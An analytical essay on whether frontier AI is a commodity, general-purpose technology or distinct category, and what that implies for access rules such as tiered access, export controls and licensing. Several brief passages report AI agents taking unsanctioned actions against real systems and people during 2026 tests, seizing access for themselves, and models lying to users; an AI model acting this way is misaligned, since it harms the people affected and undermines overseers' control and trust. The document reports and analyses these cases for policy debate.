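# Frontier AI as a commodity or as a category of its own, and what follows for access policy

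## The dispute and its terms

Governments, companies and researchers disagree about what kind of thing an advanced AI model is. Some describe AI as a general capability, like electricity or information technology, that should spread widely and that the law should govern at the point of use. Others hold that the most capable models differ in kind from ordinary software, because they are dangerous or will reshape institutions, and that someone must therefore decide who may use them. The question became urgent on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026).

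### General-purpose models and how they reach users

A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many different tasks, such as translating a letter, writing code or summarising a contract, although its developer did not build it for any one of them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) traces the legal concept to the European Union's AI Act of 2024. The Act defines such a model by its "significant generality" and its competence at a wide range of tasks. The definition expressly includes models trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision, in which the model learns by predicting hidden parts of the data, so nobody has to label it by hand. Training produces a very long list of numbers, called the model's parameters or weights. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

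Much of the dispute depends on Schwab and colleagues' point that training fixes what a model can do, that every product built on the model inherits those abilities, and that no single product reveals all of them. A regulator who looks only at uses may therefore miss a danger in the model itself, while one who looks only at the model will burden many harmless uses.

Users reach these models in two ways. The first is hosted access, in which the weights stay on servers run by the developer or a cloud company. A person logs in through a website, or a program sends requests through an application programming interface (API), and the provider can log each request, limit what the model will answer, or cut the customer off. Customers often connect indirectly, through other software. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises companies to check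 internal tools, sales platforms and code-management systems for automatic calls to the two models, since cutting off access at the server stops all of them.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. The developer cannot recall the copies or watch what people do with them, and users can train the model further, including to do things the developer tried to block. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked outside organisations to criticise its risk assessment for gpt-oss, its open-weight model. The assessment dealt largely with training of that kind. The value of restricting a hosted model depends partly on the open-weight lag, the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its appearance in an open-weight one. Once an open-weight model has the capability, a user whom the provider turns away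 can download that model instead.

### What counts as a frontier model

A frontier model is, roughly, a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability yet reached. There is no agreement on a more precise definition. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (Ravindran, Venkataraghavan et al., 2026) sorts the competing definitions by the criterion each one uses.

Many definitions are relative and count a model as frontier if it matches the best models. The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit used such a definition, without saying how close the match must be. Brundage and colleagues place a model or system at the frontier if its performance on a broad suite of general benchmarks is no more than a year behind the state of the art. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts a model as frontier if it outperforms all others that have been in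 wide use for at least twelve months, either on ordinary benchmarks or on tests of high-risk capabilities. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) uses a broader definition, which sets no numerical threshold and includes models that lead in a single specialised field, as well as agents and robots built on such models. By contrast, the definition of Brundage and colleagues excludes a model that excels at designing pathogens and fails at everything else. They acknowledge this and suggest separate thresholds for particular dangers.

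Other definitions add danger to capability. Ravindran and colleagues quote one that covers highly capable models that "could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". The US government adopted a narrow version in June 2026 with President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", using classified benchmarks of their skill at cyber operations. General ability is not a criterion, and developers cannot look up the threshold.

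Legislators have tended to prefer training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's Senate Bill 53 sets its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and the EU presumes "systemic risk" above 10<sup>25</sup>. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of proxy is easy to administer and that a company can predict whether the rule will apply to it. They also explain why it has become a worse proxy over time. Early rules counted the compute of pre-training, the long first phase of learning from data. Developers now get a growing share of a model's ability from reinforcement learning afterwards and from letting the model compute for longer when it answers a question.

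Finally, some critics hold that "frontier AI" is a marketing term for something hypothetical, and that it draws attention away from harms already under way. They may well be right about attention. But it is harder to call the subject hypothetical after July 2026. As Schwab and colleagues note, the UK AI Security Institute and two developers published accounts that month of AI agents that took unsanctioned action against real systems and people during tests.

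Suppose a company in Paris trains a model with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and the model performs about as well as the world's best did six months earlier, except that it is poor at breaking into computers. Brundage and colleagues would call it a frontier model. The EU would presume that it carries systemic risk, because its training compute is five times the EU threshold. California would not count it, because its compute is half the state's threshold, and the National Security Agency would presumably have no interest in a model that is poor at breaking into computers. Real classifications also depend on the definition used. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada both fall below California's threshold on published third-party estimates of training compute, and on that basis Schwab and colleagues classify France and Canada as countries without a frontier developer. A relative definition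 might have led to a different classification.

### Four claims that people run together

People who want AI to spread freely tend to make four claims as if they were one. The first is that AI is a general-purpose technology, meaning one that is used across the economy, keeps improving, and leads to further inventions by its users. The second is that it is a commodity, meaning a good whose suppliers are interchangeable to the buyer and so compete mainly on price. The third is that it is a public utility, which provides an essential service under regulation, often with a duty to serve all customers on fair terms. The fourth is that it is ordinary software, which needs no category of its own because the general law of contracts, products and crime can deal with it.

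Each of these can be true of something while the other three are false:

- Advanced computer chips are a general-purpose technology. Very few firms can make the best ones, no rule obliges those firms to serve everyone, and a chip is not software.
- Ammonium nitrate is a commodity. Farmers buy it as fertiliser from whoever sells it cheapest. It prompts no stream of inventions and nobody has a right to a supply of it.
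- Piped water is a utility. The household cannot choose among suppliers, and the product hardly changes from one decade to the next.
- A payroll program is ordinary software. It does one job, the customer would find it painful to replace, and the vendor may turn customers away.

Ammonium nitrate is both a fertilizer and an ingredient of bombs, and many governments restrict who may buy it. It is dual use, meaning that it serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. Sacks of it are interchangeable, but that does not make them safe. Similarly, if AI models were proven to have become a commodity, we would learn about prices and bargaining power, but not about whether the models are dangerous.

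The comparison of AI to electricity probably explains much of the confusion. Electricity is a general-purpose technology, generators sell it as a commodity on wholesale markets, and most households get it from a utility, so a person who makes the comparison may have any of the three in mind. American export rules add to the confusion because they use "commodity" to mean a physical article, as distinct from software and technology, regardless of how much its sellers compete.

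### Description, prediction and prescription

"AI is a utility" can also be a description, a prediction or a prescription. As a description, it means that people and firms already depend on AI as they depend on the power grid, which researchers could check against current records of use and outages. As a prediction, it means that they will come to depend on AI in this way, and the evidence is a trend and an argument that the trend will continue. As a prescription, it means that the law should oblige providers to serve everyone on fair terms. Usage data alone cannot establish the prescription, which also requires a premise about what governments owe to people who depend on a service.

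People on the other side of the dispute shift between meanings in the same way. They may use "Frontier models are dangerous" to describe what a model did in a test last month, to forecast what its successors will do, or to demand that someone restrict them. Two people can agree that a model finds software flaws and still disagree about who should have it. One wants to limit access to a few users, while the other wants every hospital and small bank to have the model before criminals do.

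The two vocabularies can also be used together. Brundage and colleagues write that AI is rapidly becoming critical societal infrastructure, which is the language of the electricity camp, but in the same paper they ask for special scrutiny of frontier developers. They base this partly on the prediction of many experts that these systems will outperform people at most tasks within some years. Executive Order 14409 states that advanced AI raises new national security considerations, but it prescribes only voluntary cooperation for the developers of frontier models.

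### The means of access policy

Access policy means the rules, public or private, on who may use a model, in what form, for what purposes and under what checks. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that developers' own safety frameworks and the compute thresholds in law specify what a developer must do as capability rises, but include little about who may then obtain that capability. The measures that do address access range from light to heavy.

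Terms of use are the lightest restriction. The provider states in a contract what customers may not do. For example, Anthropic insisted that the US military not use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to The Indian Express's *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable*. Terms bind people who intend to keep them or whom the provider catches breaking them. They also hinder honest security researchers, and Brundage and colleagues point out that some have to break the terms to test a model.

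Any rule that depends on who the user is requires identity checks. Anthropic said in June that it could not block only foreign nationals at short notice, so it disabled the two models for everyone.

Tiered access gives verified users capabilities that the general public does not get. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, were an example. In Fable 5, the public version, filters detect sensitive requests about cybersecurity or biology and pass them to a less capable model. Mythos 5 lacks some of those safeguards, and Anthropic gave it to a limited group. The company had earlier shared a predecessor, Mythos Preview, with selected organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing.

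In pre-release testing, outsiders examine a model before the public can use it. Executive Order 14409 provides for a voluntary form, in which a developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model. This gives the government time to prepare but no veto. Licensing does include a veto, since nobody may release or obtain a model without official permission. The order expressly withholds authority for any mandatory licensing scheme.

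An export control is a licence requirement that depends on which foreign country or foreign national would receive the item. Its place in the ranking is debatable because it may change nothing for a citizen at home but can amount to a ban for a foreign engineer in the same office.

The most restrictive position is prohibition. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) describes companion bills by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, both still in committee. The bills would halt systems trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations until a federal review process existed, and would ban artificial superintelligence outright, with prison terms of up to 20 years.

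A company can adopt any measure up to and including pre-release testing on its own, but licensing, export control and a general prohibition require a state. Identity checks and access tiers also require the model to be hosted, because a developer cannot check who is running a downloaded copy.

### "Super intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". The order's stated reason, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), is that the new term better captures "the promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology, which is both a description and a prediction.

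The order has little legal effect. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the order binds only agencies, does not change statutes or earlier regulations, and for now defines the new term exactly as federal law already defines "artificial intelligence". The president's science adviser had until late November to propose a new statutory definition, which only Congress could enact. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Calls AI "A Very Bad and Inaccurate Name"* (2026), Trump promised on 27 October to ban the old term in official documents "and everything else", but the order does not reach that far.

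Critics object mainly that researchers already use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that far surpasses people at practically everything. David Krueger, an AI professor who founded the advocacy group Evitable, adds in The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk, Jensen Huang & Other Trump Allies Adopt 'Super Intelligence'* that such a system would be very difficult, perhaps impossible, to control. In The Week's *'Artificial' or 'super'?*, the digital ethicist Simon Coghlan says that the term exaggerates what AI can do now, and the computer scientist Pedro Domingos calls the change of name "just marketing", convenient for developers who want to play up their products. In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Sinha (2026) objects more broadly to both the old name and the new one, arguing that humanlike metaphors for computation misdirect public concern and derail law and policy.

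The overlap in terms could cause practical trouble. The executive branch now uses "Super Intelligence" for everything that federal law counts as AI, including programs that recommend films, while the Sanders and Casar bills would make "superintelligence" a crime.

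## AI compared with electricity and information technology

People who compare AI to electricity usually mean that it is a general-purpose technology. Economic historians have measured how electricity spread and when it raised productivity, so the comparison can be tested. If AI follows the same course, its benefits will take decades to arrive and will depend mostly on what its users do with it, so rules that keep users away from it will hold back those benefits. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025).

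### The marks of a general-purpose technology

In a 1995 paper, the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the three marks of a general-purpose technology: wide use, continuing improvement and further inventions by users. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) quotes Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's example of the electric motor, which lowered factories' energy costs but brought larger gains by allowing new factory designs.

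AI models keep improving. In 2023, GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam. By 2026, AI was writing most new code, Narayanan told the magazine Persuasion that year. People also build inventions on AI models. Google, for example, added language models to its fuzzing tools, which feed a program unusual inputs until something breaks. Narayanan and Kapoor report that these tools now find security flaws in open-source software more effectively.

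It is harder to say whether AI has spread to most sectors. One model can draft a contract for a law firm and a lesson plan for a school, so nearly every sector could use it. But Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's criterion requires actual use, and in 2026 only about a fifth of American firms told the Census Bureau they used AI.

AI probably qualifies as a general-purpose technology, or soon will, but the criteria are easy to meet. David and Wright, who worry that the concept "may be getting out of hand", discuss a list that other economists drew up using similar criteria. It includes the waterwheel, the laser, the internet and even the factory system. The group is so mixed that belonging to it doesn't show whether a technology is safe to hand to everyone. The comparison is more useful as a guide to pace.

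### How factories took up electricity

In the late 1980s, economists were puzzled that computers had filled offices without a visible rise in productivity. The economic historian Paul David (1990) replied that the same thing had happened with electricity. He wrote that an observer in 1900 could have seen electric generators "everywhere but in the productivity statistics".

American factories took decades to adopt electricity. Thomas Edison built generating stations in Manhattan and London in 1881 and was selling electricity as a commodity within a year, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*. A factory probably first used it to drive machinery in 1883, according to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983). Yet in 1899, by David's figures, electric motors made up less than 5% of the capacity for driving machines in American factories, and 3% of homes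 had electric light. Motors reached half of factory capacity around 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929.

Productivity in American manufacturing began to grow quickly only in the 1920s. David and Wright measure it as total factor productivity, which is output relative to the combined input of labour and capital. It had grown by less than 1% a year for some three decades. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries.

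The way steam-powered factories worked helps explain the delay. A single engine turned metal shafts that ran along the ceiling of each floor, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. The shafts turned all day even when few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop the whole factory. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whether or not this suited the work. The first owners to buy electric motors replaced only the steam engine and kept the shafts and belts. Devine describes a Connecticut textile mill in 1895 where one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old belts and pulleys. Engineers then tried "group drive", with a separate motor and a short shaft for each cluster of machines, and later "unit drive", with a motor for each machine.

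Unit drive made the overhead shafts unnecessary, so owners could put up light, single-storey factories, arrange the machines in the order in which materials passed through them, and close one department for alterations while the rest kept running. David and Wright trace much of the productivity gain to these changes. But an owner needed a new factory to get the full benefit, and it rarely paid to scrap a steam-powered one that still worked. Power from central stations also did not become much cheaper until after 1914–1917.

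David and Wright identify a second cause of the 1920s boom, which comparisons between AI and electricity tend to omit. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers hired more carefully and kept their workers longer. The boom came from the combination of electrification and this changed labour market, at a time when investment was high. A different labour market might have brought the gains sooner or later, so the forty-year delay is a poor basis for forecasting AI's effects.

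### The argument that AI is normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor describe their thesis as a description of AI, a prediction and a prescription all at once. Their argument can be set out as three premises and a conclusion:

1. Invention, application and diffusion run at different speeds. A laboratory may improve its methods quickly, but companies still have to turn them into products, and people have to change how they work before the products do much good.
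2. Safety and the workings of organisations limit the speed of application and diffusion.
3. Capability is not power. An AI system may be able to do a great deal and still have little control over the world, because people decide what it has access to.
4. Governments should therefore build resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, and should avoid restricting the spread of the technology.

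Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, gives an example of each stage. The language model was the invention, and the AI code editor is a product based on it. Early adopters use the editor to make simple apps for themselves. In the final stage, people adapt to the technology, and software might become highly personal.

Narayanan and Kapoor support their point about safety mainly by comparing games with cars. The program AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human within hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop, in which better technology allowed more driving, which produced better data, but it took them over two decades because they could not let cars learn by crashing repeatedly. Most organisations also rely on unwritten knowledge, so a developer cannot simply train a model on it. For the same reason, Narayanan and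 Kapoor distrust benchmarks. A bar exam tests the recall of legal knowledge, at which language models excel, but measures little of the judgement needed for a legal filing.

They define "power" as the ability to change one's environment. They expect AI capabilities to keep rising indefinitely, but think people can prevent these capabilities from turning into power with audits, monitoring, automatic shut-offs and "least privilege", the security principle that each system gets only the access its task requires. They also think a person working with AI tools will match an AI working alone at most tasks that matter.

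Many readers took "normal" to mean "unimportant". Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, replied that electricity was normal in their sense, and that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. They restated their thesis as a causal claim that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, long after a laboratory has developed it, and that society can intervene at many points in between. They called this a "very weak claim" that many readers find almost tautological.

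The claim that harm occurs at deployment is hard to deny, but it is too weak to support the advice against restrictions on its own. A person can accept it and still conclude that governments should control who can deploy the most dangerous models. To rule that out, Narayanan and Kapoor need further arguments about whether restrictions work and what drawbacks they have.

Other critics think the speed of change is the wrong thing to argue about. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035. She asks instead whether AI will change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has, and thinks it might. That question may matter more in the long run, but answering it would not settle whom a government should allow to use a model next year.

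### What the adoption figures measure

OpenAI counts 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users, and by that measure AI is already widespread. But in the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% over eight months, which suggests that most of the economy has yet to start using it.

Both figures can be right because one counts individual users and the other counts firms. Anyone in the world who types one question a week is a weekly user, which costs nothing and requires nobody's permission. Before a firm adopts AI, it has to choose a product, decide which data the product may see, train the staff and find the money. The survey also gives a three-person bakery the same weight as a bank, and a manager who fills it in may not know that many employees use ChatGPT on private accounts.

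Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected in 2025 to a similar comparison, in which about 40% of American adults had taken up generative AI within two years of its mass-market release, against 20% for personal computers within three years. Computers were expensive, and the comparison doesn't account for how many hours people spent using each technology. Depending on the measure, they wrote, AI may have spread much more slowly than the personal computer.

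The historical figures for electricity measure the share of machine power that came from electric motors, not the share of firms that had them. A factory with one electric motor and steam everywhere else barely raised the share of machine power, but a survey of firms "using electricity" would have counted it in full. As a rough comparison, the share of firms using AI rose four points in eight months, or six points a year, while electric motors' share of machine power rose a little over two points a year between 1899 and 1919. AI seems to be reaching firms faster than electricity did, but the share of firms that use a technology at all is normally well above the share of work they do with it.

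McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, comes closer to measuring how deeply firms use AI. It found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision), compared with 27% a year earlier. Yet the share reporting any effect on earnings before interest and taxes stayed at 37%.

We should expect that if companies are doing what the Connecticut mill did when it attached a new motor to old belts. We should also expect it if agents are not very useful, or if competition forces companies to pass their savings on to customers. Higher earnings at companies that had reorganised their work around AI, but not at the others, would support the electricity comparison.

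The wider economy looked much the same in the first half of 2026. The journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about AI's dangers, accepts their account of the labour market. Their reply to him, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (2026), lists his reasons: average economic growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. These figures can hide losses in particular groups. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, reported substantial job losses among copywriters and translators in 2025. Still, the premise that use lags behind invention fits the evidence from 2026 fairly well.

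### Diffusion and national power

If use lags behind invention, a country can lead in one and trail in the other. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that states gain more from spreading a general-purpose technology throughout the economy than from inventing it first or dominating the new industry. In the late nineteenth century, for example, Germany led the world in chemicals, but Ding attributes the rise of the United States to the many ordinary engineers who carried new machine methods from one industry to the next.

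Narayanan and Kapoor rely on Ding when they urge governments to invest in training, open data and a reliable power grid. His argument also supports broad access to AI at home, since a country gains little from a model that its own hospitals and manufacturers cannot use. The implications for access abroad are less clear. If a country's power comes from using AI, a government that wants to hold back a rival has a reason to restrict the rival's use of AI as well as its laboratories. Ding's argument can therefore be cited in support of both free diffusion and export controls.

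### Whether AI could speed up its own adoption

Electrification was slow partly because people had to redesign the factories and learn to run them. AI might do much of the equivalent work itself. A capable model could study a company's procedures, propose better ones, and write the software that connects the model to the company's old systems. In the Persuasion interview, Yascha Mounk asked Narayanan why companies built around AI from the start could not replace much of the human judgement that now slows things down.

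Narayanan's evidence comes from software engineering, where adoption has been fastest. He divides the job into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering it, which includes checking, maintaining and taking responsibility for the result. Each is about a third of the work. He says AI has reduced the time spent writing code, and the other two parts have grown to fill the time saved. The number of employed software engineers is still rising, though perhaps more slowly than before.

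If writing code takes a third of the time on a project, and AI reduced that time to zero without changing the rest, each project would take two-thirds as long and an engineer could complete 50% more of them. That is a large gain, but the engineer would still be needed for the rest of the work.

However, this describes the job as it was in 2026, and checking and maintenance may not stay with people. Accountability is more likely to, because customers and courts want a person to answer for failures, but companies and legislators could change that convention too. A new company also has no old plant to replace, and waiting for old plants to wear out caused much of the delay in electrification. Mounk's objection therefore weakens the estimate of "decades" more than it weakens the claim that there will be a delay.

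A more extreme version of the objection is that AI will repeatedly improve its own design until no bottleneck remains. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their September 2025 guide that many limits on AI lie outside the AI systems, so a better design does not remove them. Drug trials are an example from the original essay. A model may propose a drug in an afternoon, but researchers still have to give it to patients and wait for the results.

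### Machines that act

Unlike electricity, AI agents pursue goals, sometimes in ways that nobody asked for. Prospect contrasts Narayanan and Kapoor with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who told the New York Times that current models lie to their users and apparently know that what they say is false.

Narayanan and Kapoor had already accepted in April 2025 that leading models show some deceptive behaviour. They consider it an engineering problem that developers can detect in testing and ordinary controls can contain. They also argue that organisations would not give an unreliable system important work, because they would have seen it fail at something smaller. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

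This assumes that AI systems get power only when someone grants it. Accounts from July 2026 of agents taking unsanctioned actions during tests cast doubt on that assumption. No organisation had seen those agents succeed at small tasks and then given them access to other people's computers. An agent that is good at breaking into systems can take some kinds of access for itself.

One can fairly reply that the tests lacked adequate containment, and that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend tighter privileges and better monitoring. But the incidents show that the controls can fail even when specialists run them, and a small company will probably do worse. On the evidence of 2026, the premise that capability is not power is the weakest of the three.

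In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor called catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI acts against its user's or developer's intentions on a disastrous scale, a "speculative" risk. They meant that the true risk may be zero and that further observation could settle the question. The July incidents are relevant observations by that definition, although a break-in during a test is far less serious than a catastrophe.

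### Resilience against nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor use "nonproliferation" for any policy that limits how many people or organisations can obtain powerful AI, including export controls, licences to build or distribute models, and bans on open-weight models. Resilience policies aim to limit the harm AI can do once people have it. They include better email filters, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, protection for whistleblowers, incident reporting, and AI tools for people who defend computer networks.

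Their main argument against nonproliferation is that it would not hold. The techniques for building AI are public, a state can easily afford training, and better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep making AI easier to build. Nuclear nonproliferation has worked to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They point out in their 2026 reply to Thompson that AI has no such bottleneck.

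They also argue that nonproliferation leaves a society brittle. If a government relies on keeping a model secret and someone steals the weights, it has no second defence. When everyone depends on a few models, one flaw exposes everyone, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through machines that all ran Microsoft Windows.

A model cannot reliably distinguish good uses from bad ones. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or from a thief who wants an employee's password. The evidence of the thief's plan is in his own software, which the model cannot access. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse belong downstream, for instance in the email system that receives the message.

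The history of software gives some support to the case for broad access to AI. The US government once put export controls on encryption, investigated a programmer for releasing encryption software, and proposed a back door for the police. Courts and later administrations undid most of this, and encryption went on to secure online banking and shopping. Fuzzing tools, which test software automatically, have long found flaws on a scale no human could match. They were free to everyone, and on balance they helped defenders, who had better access than attackers to the systems being tested.

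However, the argument is weaker when applied to misuse. Thompson objected that AI's dangers are harder to foresee than those of earlier technologies, and in reply Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that an attacker does not have to wait for slow organisational adoption. A criminal can use a new model on the day it comes out, while a hospital has to find a budget, hire a contractor and test each repair before it touches the machines that keep patients alive. The obstacles that slow AI's effect on the economy also slow defenders, so slow adoption is a security concern even though it is reassuring about jobs.

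Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be at real risk, and that in the early years of internet worms the balance between attack and defence was for a while "completely upset". They also concede that governments have invested far too little in resilience. But if resilience is necessary and overdue, a restriction that gives time to build it is more useful than they judged in 2025.

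Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish resilience measures that help whatever AI turns out to be from those that help if AI is a normal technology but would make a superintelligent system harder to control. They put promoting open models in the second group, and recommend pursuing such measures cautiously while staying ready to change course. A government can reverse its decisions on licences or subsidies, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, so caution about open models has to come before their release.

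### What they have said about the restricted models of 2026

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that Anthropic at first judged its Mythos model too dangerous to release, then put a Mythos-class model on public sale on 9 June. Narayanan and Kapoor, replying to Thompson before President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, called efforts such as Project Glasswing important but insufficient. They wrote that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run but was no "silver bullet" while open-weight models were only months behind the best closed ones.

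This position is milder than the one they took in 2025, when they described nonproliferation as a mindset that developers as well as governments can adopt. Glasswing partly fits that description because it excluded the public, but it also gave its participants a head start in finding and repairing flaws, which is a form of resilience. A lead of a few months may be enough for this if the participants include the organisations with the weakest defences.

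They are warier of governments. They call an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts on anticipated harm, burdens people not responsible for that harm, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process. They rated voluntary testing before release, which was then only rumoured, relatively low on this scale and thought it could give defenders time to prepare. They also considered export controls on chips modest.

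The Commerce Department's order of 12 June to Anthropic ranks higher by the same test, because it burdened a developer for what others might do with its models and the executive branch imposed it without new legislation. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such measures to escalate as open-weight models catch up. They therefore want anyone who proposes one to say in advance whether it would extend to open-weight models, approval of every new release, or the movement of researchers across borders.

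## Whether frontier models are interchangeable

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that restrictions on frontier models can last, because open-weight models follow a few months behind. Others go further and say that AI is becoming a commodity. If they are right, restricting one supplier achieves little, because its customers will buy the same thing from another. A simple test of the claim is whether a buyer would switch suppliers for a small difference in price.

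### From "IT Doesn't Matter" to metered intelligence

The argument is older than language models. In "IT Doesn't Matter", a 2003 article in the Harvard Business Review, the business writer Nicholas Carr argued that computing was becoming a commodity, as railways and electric power had. Early adopters had gained an edge over their rivals, but they lost it once every company could buy the same machines and software. Carr thought companies still needed computers but should stop paying extra to be first.

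Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, wrote in January 2025 that as AI became more efficient, its use would soar and it would become "a commodity we just can't get enough of". The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a cheap reasoning model that rivalled far more costly American ones. Kannegieter (2025), in *Taking AI Commoditization Seriously*, points out that this prospect suits Microsoft's cloud business better than it suits OpenAI, in which Microsoft had invested heavily. If models become interchangeable, profits move to the applications built on them and the data centres that run them. In 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, talked of selling intelligence like electricity or water, which sounds more like a public utility than a commodity.

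Kannegieter thought in March 2025 that models had not yet become commodities but might. He explained that this would matter for safety because a laboratory's safeguards constrain only the people who use its models. If users can get the same performance elsewhere, self-regulation becomes much less effective and governments have to do more.

Economists would express the test as price elasticity, the percentage by which a seller's sales fall when it raises its price by 1%. Elasticity is very high for a wheat farmer, who sells almost nothing if he asks slightly more than the market price, and low for a seller with loyal customers.

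### What buyers do when prices differ

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) is a study of business customers based on data from Microsoft's Azure cloud and OpenRouter, an online marketplace that gives app developers access to hundreds of models. Providers in this market charge by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word.

Hosting open-weight models is the part of the AI market that most resembles the wheat market. Any company with enough chips can download the weights and sell access to the model, and some models have more than 20 hosts. Demirer and colleagues compared daily prices and usage among hosts of the same model and estimated an elasticity of about 1.1. This means a host that raised its price by 10% would lose about 10% of its usage, while a wheat farmer who did the same would lose nearly all sales. Although the weights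 are identical, hosts differ in speed, reliability and what they do with customers' data. The estimate also covers only the short run, and developers who have connected an app to one host may not check prices every day.

Price differences are much larger between open and closed models. Open models cost roughly 90% less than closed models with the same score on an index of benchmarks. Yet their share of tokens on OpenRouter rose only from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. If buyers saw the two as interchangeable, closed models would have lost almost all their customers. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the index may miss something buyers care about, or that buyers may value open models less because of privacy, brand or weaker customer support. Under either explanation, closed models don't meet the test for a commodity.

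Buyers switch when a better model appears, but they shop around little and often stay with the same supplier. None of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had existed in February. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, usage of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as usage of the new model rose, while usage of the leading OpenAI and Google models barely changed. On Azure, the share of firms using more than one model doubled in two years to about half, but most of those firms still put over 90% of their usage through a single model.

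*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, also concludes that language models are "not yet a commodity", because demand responds little to price. Weak price response is poor evidence for this, since people buy about as much salt when its price doubles, although no seller of salt has any power over the price. The study's better evidence is that businesses with critical tasks pay high prices for particular models, while developers hesitate to build on many nearly free models that are not quite reliable.

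Traders also cannot keep token prices in line through resale, as they do with commodities. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) points out that a buyer uses up a token at the moment of purchase and cannot store or resell it, so no trader can buy from a cheap supplier and undercut an expensive one. The paper also reports prices ranging from $0.15 per million tokens for GPT-4o mini to $15 for Claude Opus. That range alone is weak evidence against interchangeability, since coffee and crude oil come in grades too. The test is whether buyers treat suppliers of the same grade as interchangeable, and in 2025 most of them evidently did not.

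### How fast prices fall

The best evidence for the commodity claim is how fast the price of a given capability falls. Demirer and colleagues found that the cheapest model at the level of GPT-4 cost about a thousandth of what such a model had cost two years earlier, a fall of about 32-fold a year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates the fall at 50-fold a year, while Gundlach and colleagues put it at only 5- to 10-fold.

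Much of the difference between the estimates arises because Epoch AI and Demirer and colleagues track the price of a token, while Gundlach and colleagues track the cost of running a whole benchmark. Many newer models write out long reasoning before they answer, and the customer pays for those tokens. If the price of a token falls tenfold but the model uses five times as many tokens, the customer's bill only halves. For somebody who wants an answer, the slower rate of decline, based on benchmark costs, is therefore more useful. The result also depends on the level of capability chosen. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of matching o1, an OpenAI reasoning model from late 2024, fell, if anything, faster than the price of matching GPT-4.

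Customers have mostly spent these savings on better models. Through 2025 the average price paid on OpenRouter stayed near $1 per million tokens of input and between $2 and $4 per million tokens of output, while the models in use became more capable.

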